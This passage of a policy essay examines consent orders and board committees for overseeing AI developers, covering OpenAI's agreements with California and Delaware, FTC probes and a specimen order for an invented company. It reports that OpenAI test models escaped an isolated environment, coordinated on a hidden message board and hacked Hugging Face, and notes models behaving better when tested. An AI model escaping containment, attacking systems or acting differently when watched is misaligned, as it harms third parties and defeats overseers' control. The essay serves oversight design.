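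If a committee leaves no public trace, that is only weak evidence that it isn't working. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a committee is equally likely to work or not, and that a working committee would leave no public trace 90% of the time. Finding no trace then lowers the observer's estimate that it works only from 50% to 47%. By the same reasoning, companies should get little credit for influence that nobody can see.

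Meta's order has probably worked in part. It helped to build a large privacy programme, and the thousands of people reviewing products must have changed many small decisions. But the tracking on Android phones suggests that the programme could still miss or allow something serious, and there is no public evidence that the committee has refused Zuckerberg anything he badly wanted.

A drafter can make the next order easier to judge at little cost. The order could require the company to publish, every year, how many products it reviewed, changed and rejected, and how often the committee disagreed with management. An outside firm could measure the harm before the order takes effect and repeat the measurement every two years. The committee could also keep a list of the decisions it changed, which the regulator would publish after five years, once most of the trade secrets in it had lost their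 value.

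## Conditions on an AI developer's board: OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that, unlike Meta's privacy committee, is publicly known to have delayed products. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to promise that the committee would keep its powers. They had a say because a charity controls the company.

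### Why two attorneys general had power over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The new company would have run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in areas such as health care and education.

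The beneficiaries of a charity usually cannot sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so the attorney general sues on their behalf. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine them. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state, including those from other states. After both attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company.

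OpenAI restructured on October 28, 2025 under a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between California Attorney General Bonta and the OpenAI nonprofit, and a statement of no objection from Delaware Attorney General Jennings. Neither document is a consent order. Neither state filed a complaint, no judge reviewed the terms, and OpenAI paid no penalty. In return for OpenAI's promises, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete.

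The memorandum works like a contract. It has no end date, both sides must agree in writing to terminate it, and disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco. Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties, although many of the promises concern the company. The attorney general would therefore probably have to enforce those promises through the nonprofit.

The FTC gains leverage after a first order, but the attorneys general had most of theirs before they agreed to anything, when they could have delayed or blocked the restructuring by objecting. The new company raised another $122 billion in March 2026, and a judge would now be very reluctant to undo the restructuring.

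### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the company, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares with voting rights on directors. But these rights last only while the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up.

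The most original term is the mission-only clause in the new company's charter. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director who delays a profitable product for safety reasons therefore does not have to show that the delay serves shareholders.

The clause covers everything the safety committee decides, but the memorandum does not define safety and security issues any further. It also does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may conflict too. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the original plan, pointed this out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

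The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company and the nonprofit also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and send Bonta a copy. OpenAI has not published that contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

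The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive about safety. This does not help the chair if staff withhold information from the directors too. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the restructuring closed and still holds it.

The agreements let directors sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. At the restructuring, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's, and OpenAI had a year to find one more director who would serve only the nonprofit. Directors who sit on both must take annual training on their duties to each, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies, much as Facebook's nominating committee does.

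The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta may hire experts to review any of these changes at the nonprofit's expense. The clause does not let him hire experts to evaluate a new model, so he has to rely on his ordinary powers and on regular meetings, held quarterly with the company's senior managers and twice a year with members of a nonprofit board committee. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but the memorandum does not require an outside assessor like Facebook's.

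### How the terms compare with Facebook's order

| | Facebook, 2020 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the directors | Shareholders elect them, and the board can nominate only people its nominating committee recommends | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors |
| Who can remove them | Shareholders, with a two-thirds vote if the reason is good-faith work on the privacy committee | The nonprofit's board, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
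| Duties to shareholders | Unchanged | Set aside on safety and security |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk limits |
| What follows a breach | Civil penalties and injunctions | A lawsuit, with no set penalty |

OpenAI's shareholders would find it hard to remove a director whom the nonprofit supports. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter requires a two-thirds vote to remove a director, and shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit owned 26% of the ordinary shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would have needed 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds. Mark Zuckerberg needs only about a seventh of other shareholders' votes to reach that threshold at Meta. But OpenAI's nonprofit could sell its ordinary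 shares and keep only its Class N shares, and the other shareholders would then need two-thirds of their own votes.

The company's shareholders cannot remove the chair of the safety committee, because he is not on the company's board. But the memorandum does not stop the nonprofit's other directors from replacing him or any other member of the committee. Facebook's board, by contrast, needs its nominating committee's recommendation to make such a change.

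Enforcement is the weakest point, because no court has entered the memorandum as a judgment and Bonta would have to sue over any breach. Both attorneys general keep their powers over charities, so they could also sue the nonprofit's directors for putting profit ahead of the mission. Such a case would be hard to win against a committee that had met, heard from experts and recorded its reasons for allowing a release.

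### What the committee has done

Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a suit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, against its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had held up a model many other times by asking for more information. He also said nobody had pushed back.

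This suggests that the committee does change decisions, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee is older than the agreements, so it might have delayed the same models without them. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish its decisions, so the public learned of the delays only because of a lawsuit.

The committee faced a harder problem in the summer of 2026 that did not involve a release. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. OpenAI's agents, which are models working on tasks by themselves, had been communicating on an improvised message board since May. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that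 stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The committee oversees model development as well as releases, so it could probably have demanded a halt to the tests. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A power to halt releases is of little use when a model causes damage before anyone decides to release it. The committee's wider power over development could help, but its part-time directors can use it only if staff report such events quickly.

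### The one-year deadline and the critics

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of California's terms. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed that it had met eight more, mostly because no public information suggested a breach. It considered three potentially breached: the mission-only clause, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for an independent majority on the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Outsiders could therefore confirm compliance with only a quarter of the terms.

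The complaint about resources is the most convincing. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The complaint about the mission-only clause is weaker because the Hugging Face attack shows that staff made bad decisions, not that directors put profits first.

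When the group wrote its report, OpenAI had not yet named a second director to serve only the nonprofit. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and had since worked on evaluating AI models for the U.S. government. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's text calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean someone already on its board in October 2025, but even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

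Christiano is unlikely to approve OpenAI's decisions without scrutiny. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the September report point by point. Its closest reply is the announcement of Christiano's appointment, in which the OpenAI Foundation credited the two attorneys general with strengthening its governance and welcomed people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". In November the company announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These evaluations partly make up for the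 lack of a required assessor, but they are voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably end them.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about hacking risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and then sued the company in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

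Neither of those claims depends on the memorandum. A regulator who wants to punish past conduct can seek remedies under deception and nuisance law that the memorandum lacks. If the case settles, the terms will probably go into a court judgment, which would give California a real consent decree over OpenAI that it could enforce through contempt.

### Plans to list OpenAI's shares

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum does not forbid a listing, and a listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force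 after a listing.

Once the shares trade, their price will reflect every delay. This puts pressure on the nonprofit too, because it owns shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that its stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion, if all the money raised in March 2026 went into new shares. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Even directors who serve only the nonprofit therefore have a reason to favour speed, since a higher share price would give it more money to spend.

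Some critics want regulators to step in before OpenAI lists its shares. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit his agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. In the July article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar urged the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed its governance risks. A listing could help with enforcement, though, because OpenAI would have to describe the nonprofit's powers to investors, and the SEC or shareholders could sue if the description were misleading.

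### Whether overlapping directors make the control nominal

In July 2026 the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). After Christiano's appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but these nine people would mostly be using that power on themselves. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if those directors were loyal mainly to the company.

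Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial links to the company or its market among the ten who served before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models, and Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers.

The mission-only clause is the best reply to the critics. It requires directors to put the mission first on safety and security whichever board they are acting for, so serving on both does not give them conflicting legal duties. Directors on both boards also know the business well, and research suggests that outside directors are most useful when they can get information easily. The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, and he says the committee has obtained delays without resistance.

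That reply applies only to safety and security, and the directors on both boards will often decide what counts as a safety or security matter. They may also hold a majority on the safety committee. When the committee took its present form in September 2024, Kolter's fellow members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who now sit on both boards. If all three are still members, they have three of its five votes, and directors who serve only the nonprofit have two.

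The nonprofit's control over releases is more than nominal, because the committee has used it. Its power to remove the company's directors is closer to nominal, since the nine directors would have to vote against one of their own. Separate boards would help, but they might not be enough. In November 2023, when the nonprofit had full legal control, its board dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within five days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

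## Writing an order that would bind an AI unit inside a listed company

Two American orders already cover some of the AI work inside large listed companies. The FTC's 2020 order against Facebook applies when an AI product uses personal data, and the 2025 judgment against Google in the search case applies to how Google distributes its chatbot. Neither deals with whether a model is dangerous. A regulator who wants an order that covers this danger must first find a legal basis for it, then settle several questions that privacy and antitrust orders do not raise.

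### What the Facebook and Google orders already cover

The privacy review in the FTC order applies to any new or modified "product, service, or practice" that uses personal data. Training a model on users' posts is such a practice, so the review can come before anyone outside the company sees the model. But the review covers only risks to the data, and the order would not require one for a model that could write malware but used no personal data.

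The order's definition of the respondent also leaves a possible loophole. The definition covers every subsidiary and division that Facebook controls for most purposes, but only Facebook and WhatsApp, with their successors and assigns, for the privacy programme and the assessor. The programme applies to researchers in a division of Meta because they work for Meta itself. If Meta moved them to a new subsidiary, it could argue that the programme did not apply to the subsidiary's own products, and the FTC would have to argue that the subsidiary was a successor. Meta would have to report the change, but could do so up to 14 days after making it.

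Judge Amit Mehta signed the Google judgment on December 5, 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The judgment bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its Gemini app as a condition of getting its app store, and it limits deals that make Gemini a default to one year. Google's *Brief in Support of Entry of Its Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) called the plaintiffs' proposals on generative AI "vastly overbroad". *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* (May, 2025) reports that Mehta declined to adopt the "relaxed" terms Google wanted.

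The judgment, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, covers only AI products that Google offers to others and whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. A specialised model for designing proteins would probably fall outside it, and so would a model that only Google's own staff use. The judgment's definition of Google is better than the FTC's definition of Facebook because it includes any Alphabet entity that "controls or oversees" the listed products, so Alphabet could not escape the judgment by moving Gemini to a sister company.

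Mehta also ordered a technical committee of five experts. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The members can question staff, inspect documents and study Google's source code and algorithms. They report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, and must tell them immediately about any suspected breach. Unlike in Microsoft's case, the plaintiffs can use the committee's reports in court to enforce the judgment.

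These experts could probably test a model for dangerous capabilities, but their authority extends only to Google's compliance with the judgment. The judgment requires each director to sign a statement every year acknowledging that a breach may lead to contempt, but it does not create a board committee.

Mehta refused some terms that a drafter of an AI order might want. According to the excerpt of his opinion in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, he rejected a duty to report investments because it was unrelated to Google's illegal conduct, and general bans on retaliation and circumvention because they were too vague. A company could consent to such terms, but a judge would still struggle to punish a breach of the vague ones.

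### Finding a legal basis

No American regulator has a general power to order a company to make its AI models safe. A drafter has to start from a violation of some other law:

| Legal basis | Who can sue | What they must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | FTC, and states under their own laws | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Companies word their promises loosely |
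| Unfairness | FTC, and many states | Substantial harm, actual or likely, that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Hard to prove before the harm happens |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | A breach of a duty such as following the company's published safety framework | Penalties of at most $1 million a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | A breach of similar duties, from January 1, 2027 | No record of enforcement yet |
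| Failure of oversight | Shareholders | Directors who consciously ignored a central risk | The company usually has to lose money first |

Deception is the most familiar basis for an order, and AI developers have made many promises about safety, but the wording of those promises can make a breach hard to prove. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety commitments it had signed the year before. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Google said it had kept its commitments, and it had labelled the early version experimental. If a promise applied before "release", a regulator would have to prove that opening an experimental version to the public counts as release.

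The FTC can bring an unfairness claim even if the company made no promise. Such a claim suits a case in which a company knowingly sold a model that helped criminals empty people's bank accounts. The FTC Act also allows the agency to act on harm that is only likely, but a judge will want evidence, and the evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened would mostly be laboratory tests.

SB 53 fits AI units better than the older laws do. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. Its full duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together have revenue above $500 million a year, so a research unit with no sales is covered if its parent is large enough. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from its internal use of its models. The Facebook order and the Google judgment cover that use only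 if personal data is involved. SB 53 does not provide for changes to a board, so the company would have to consent to any board term. A complaint under SB 53 would still help, because its allegations would be about safety and could support a safety committee.

Shareholders could use an oversight suit to ask the founder for a voting promise, but the suit would be hard to win. The board would be exposed to liability if it had never discussed the risks of its own AI models, but usually not if it had discussed them and carried on.

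### The FTC's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reports that the agency had opened the investigation that summer.

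On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. They cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Marketing materials matter because a deception case compares a company's claims with the facts. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

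On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received such demands too, but that the agency did not name them. The demands came on the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

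A demand for documents does not mean that a company has broken the law. If the investigation ends in settlements, they would apparently be each company's first with the FTC, so the agency could not threaten the penalties it used against Facebook in 2019. Its leverage could instead come from a planned share sale, which gives a company a good reason to end an investigation quickly, and from state attorneys general, who can often seek penalties for a first violation.

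### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

An order based on a state statute is less secure than it looks, because the federal government has been trying to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

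Neither an executive order nor a voluntary accord can displace a state statute such as SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Meanwhile, the administration has asked developers to supervise themselves. When it announced a voluntary accord with six companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the country would keep a self-regulatory framework.

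If Congress overrides those statutes, a company could ask a judge to drop any order terms that conflict with the new law. A drafter should therefore plead ordinary consumer-protection law alongside SB 53. California sued OpenAI under general deception and nuisance laws in November 2026, and those are harder for Congress to override without affecting every other industry.

### The White House accord and earlier proposals

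The accord contains most parts of a board-level order. Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

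The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Commitment | Date | What an order would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | December 31, 2026 | Who can dismiss its head |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Who approves the choice, and when the auditor must report |
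| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | What the controls must achieve |
| Have minimum internal standards | January 31, 2027 | Who decides whether they are strict enough |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | Who counts as independent |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. After signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

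The accord may matter more in court than its critics expect. If a company tells its customers that an outside auditor checks its models, and no auditor does, the FTC could call that deception. The company would then face a binding order over a promise it made voluntarily. The FTC could do this only if the promise were specific, so a company that signs vague commitments takes little risk.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that internal auditors who report to the board could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. He also warned that senior managers could gain undue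 influence over the auditors.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, examined audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. How the auditor is chosen, paid and given access also matters. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a harmful system look respectable. Both criticisms apply to the accord as it stands, and an order could answer them by specifying the details of the audit.

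### A specimen order

The order below is an illustration. Halden Systems is an invented company, incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York, whose founder and chief executive holds 60% of the votes. Its AI unit is a division. Halden promised customers that outside experts would test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then released a model that no outsider had tested. The FTC and California sue together in federal court. Halden and the founder agree to these terms for six years:

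1. This order binds Halden, the founder, and every entity Halden controls that trains, uses or releases a covered model.
2. A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or one that reaches a score in Schedule A on tests of cyber, biological or chemical capability.
3. A release decision is a decision to let anyone outside the testing team use a covered model, to connect it to the internet, or to remove a safeguard in Schedule B.
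4. Halden's board shall have a safety committee of three directors. None may have worked for Halden, invested with the founder or been the founder's close friend. At least one must have built or tested large AI models. The committee shall have its own budget and technical staff.
5. Committee members shall serve three-year terms as directors. The founder shall not vote to remove a member, or against a member's re-election, unless holders of most of the other votes do the same. Halden shall put an equivalent rule in its charter.
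6. The committee shall choose an assessor from at least three candidates approved by both regulators. Halden shall pay the assessor through a fund that the regulators control.
7. Before each release decision, the assessor has 15 working days to report on whether the Schedule B safeguards work, and the committee then has five working days to decide. If the assessor is late, the committee decides without the report.
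8. Halden shall not proceed if the committee finds that a Schedule B safeguard is missing or ineffective. The committee may also delay a release once, for up to 30 days, because of a danger that Schedule B does not cover.
9. If a covered model enters any computer system without permission, Halden shall tell the committee, the assessor and both regulators within 24 hours of discovering it. The committee's chair may suspend use of the model for up to seven days.
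10. Halden shall pay $10 million for each day it uses or offers a model in breach of clause 7 or 8. If the breach lasts 30 days, Halden shall not increase the computing power it uses for training until the breach ends.
11. Halden shall not transfer a covered model, or most of the team developing it, to anyone who has not agreed in writing to be bound.

The parent is the main respondent because it controls the money, the computers and the unit's managers. A division cannot sign an order separately from its company. A subsidiary can, but its parent could cut its funding or replace its directors. Google DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and did not get one, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, which suggests that a unit can secure little for itself. Because the parent has this control, the committee sits on the parent's board. If the AI unit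 were a subsidiary with its own directors, the committee's chair could also attend their meetings.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from SB 53. It is easy to check but will become less useful as developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The tests in Schedule A are meant to catch smaller models that are just as capable. Clause 3 treats internal use as a release decision because a model can do damage before it is released to the public, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

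The test of independence names the founder and covers friendship and shared investments, so it would have kept Larry Ellison off Tesla's board in 2018. Requiring only one technical expert is a compromise, because people who understand large models have often worked for an AI developer and may still own its shares, and a committee of experts alone would be hard to fill. The other two members could come from fields such as aviation or nuclear power, where directors are used to hearing that a launch is not ready.

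Clause 5 is the most important. Halden's founder would need more than half of the other shareholders' votes to remove a member, compared with a sixth under a two-thirds rule like Facebook's. The clause also covers annual elections, which Facebook's order does not. Delaware allows three-year terms if a company divides its directors into classes, so Halden might have to reorganise its whole board to comply.

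The rule for paying the assessor draws on an experiment in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Few firms can assess AI models, which would make a fully random choice impractical, so Halden's committee chooses from an approved list.

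The daily penalty is about 190 times the maximum the FTC can seek for one continuing violation. Parties to environmental consent decrees often agree to fixed penalties like this, so the regulator doesn't have to argue about how to count violations. The limit on computing power is modeled on the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets.

Halden would try to weaken all of these terms. A regulator that had to concede something could accept a smaller daily penalty, or a four-year term with the option of an extension. The founder's voting promise and the advance review should be the last terms it gives up, because without them the committee would be easy to replace and would hear about new models too late.

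### Whether the review would keep up with releases

Google's release dates show how badly an assessment every two years, as in Facebook's order, would suit AI:

| Model | Google announced it | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 6, 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 15, 2024 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 11, 2024 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 25, 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 | November 18, 2025 | 238 |

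A two-year assessment period that began with Gemini 1.0 would have ended in December 2025, with a report due 60 days later. Google would have announced all five models before the committee received a report covering the first.

Quarterly meetings like those of Facebook's privacy committee are better but still too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and GPT-5.2 on December 11. Both would have come out between the meetings of a committee that met in mid-October and mid-January. Monthly meetings would only shorten the gap, so Halden's order ties the review to the release decision instead of a fixed schedule.

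Fifteen working days plus five is four weeks, and those two OpenAI releases were only 29 days apart. At that pace, Halden would have a model under review almost constantly if the assessor started from nothing each time. The assessor should therefore work alongside Halden's staff while they train and test a model, and use the 15 days to finish. For a minor update, the assessor could compare the new model with the old one and report within a few days, as long as the assessor, not Halden, decides which updates are minor.

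### Objections to such an order

AI has no agreed safety standards like those accountants apply, and developers mostly write their own, so critics will say that an assessor cannot judge whether a model is safe. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. The specimen partly addresses these problems by limiting the assessor to named safeguards. Schedule B might require, for example, that outside specialists spend 200 hours trying to make the model help with a cyberattack, and that Halden fix whatever they find. This would not prove that the model is safe, but it would prevent Halden from passing by setting itself low standards, which was the weakness of Facebook's early assessments. The regulators and Halden would have to update the schedule at least yearly, and the order should let the judge settle any disagreement between them.

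The shortage of independent experts is a more immediate problem. The six companies that signed the accord had four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor, and they will be competing for the same few organisations. METR, one of the best known, is part of the FTC's investigation. One response would be to follow Mehta's judgment, which bars people who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, compared with a year in the Microsoft judgment. It also lets the experts hire staff at Google's expense. Halden's assessor could similarly be an accounting or security firm that hires AI specialists. Very strict rules on past employment would leave Halden with an independent assessor who couldn't do the work.

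Directors would not breach their duties to shareholders by delaying a profitable model when the order requires it, because obeying a binding order is part of those duties. The 30-day delay is less clear, because the committee chooses whether to use it. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors make in good faith, though, and an unsafe release could cost Halden far more than a month's revenue. A mission-only clause like OpenAI's would protect the directors more firmly, but Halden could adopt one only if its shareholders approved it.

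Halden might respond by moving the work to another company or another country. It could do the first without a merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company. An order that bound only successors could miss such a deal, so clause 11 covers models and teams. Moving the work abroad would help Halden less than it might expect, because the order binds the parent and whatever it controls in any country. A foreign government could still forbid a local subsidiary to share data with an American assessor, in which case Halden should have to keep covered models out of that country.

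Halden could also object on free-speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social-media companies report on how they moderate categories such as hate speech. AI developers could compare required safety reports to those reports, or argue that delaying a model is a prior restraint on its output. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot, to hold that its output was speech. The law is unsettled, but Halden would have waived most of these arguments by consenting to the order, as Musk did when he settled with the SEC. A drafter can reduce the remaining risk by requiring Halden to send reports to regulators rather than publish opinions, and by basing delays on what a model can do, not the views it expresses.

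The hardest objection to answer is that an order binds only one company. If its customers switch to a rival with weaker safeguards, the public may be no safer. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Halden would surely ask for the same exception. The specimen leaves it out because it would let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Halden would instead have to persuade the judge to change the order.

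The burden of the review also depends on what Halden's rivals do. If the other large developers keep their promises in the accord, they will also pay for auditors and board committees, and Halden's extra burden will be mainly the four-week review. Otherwise, Halden will have a fair complaint, and the regulators will have a reason to seek similar orders against the others.
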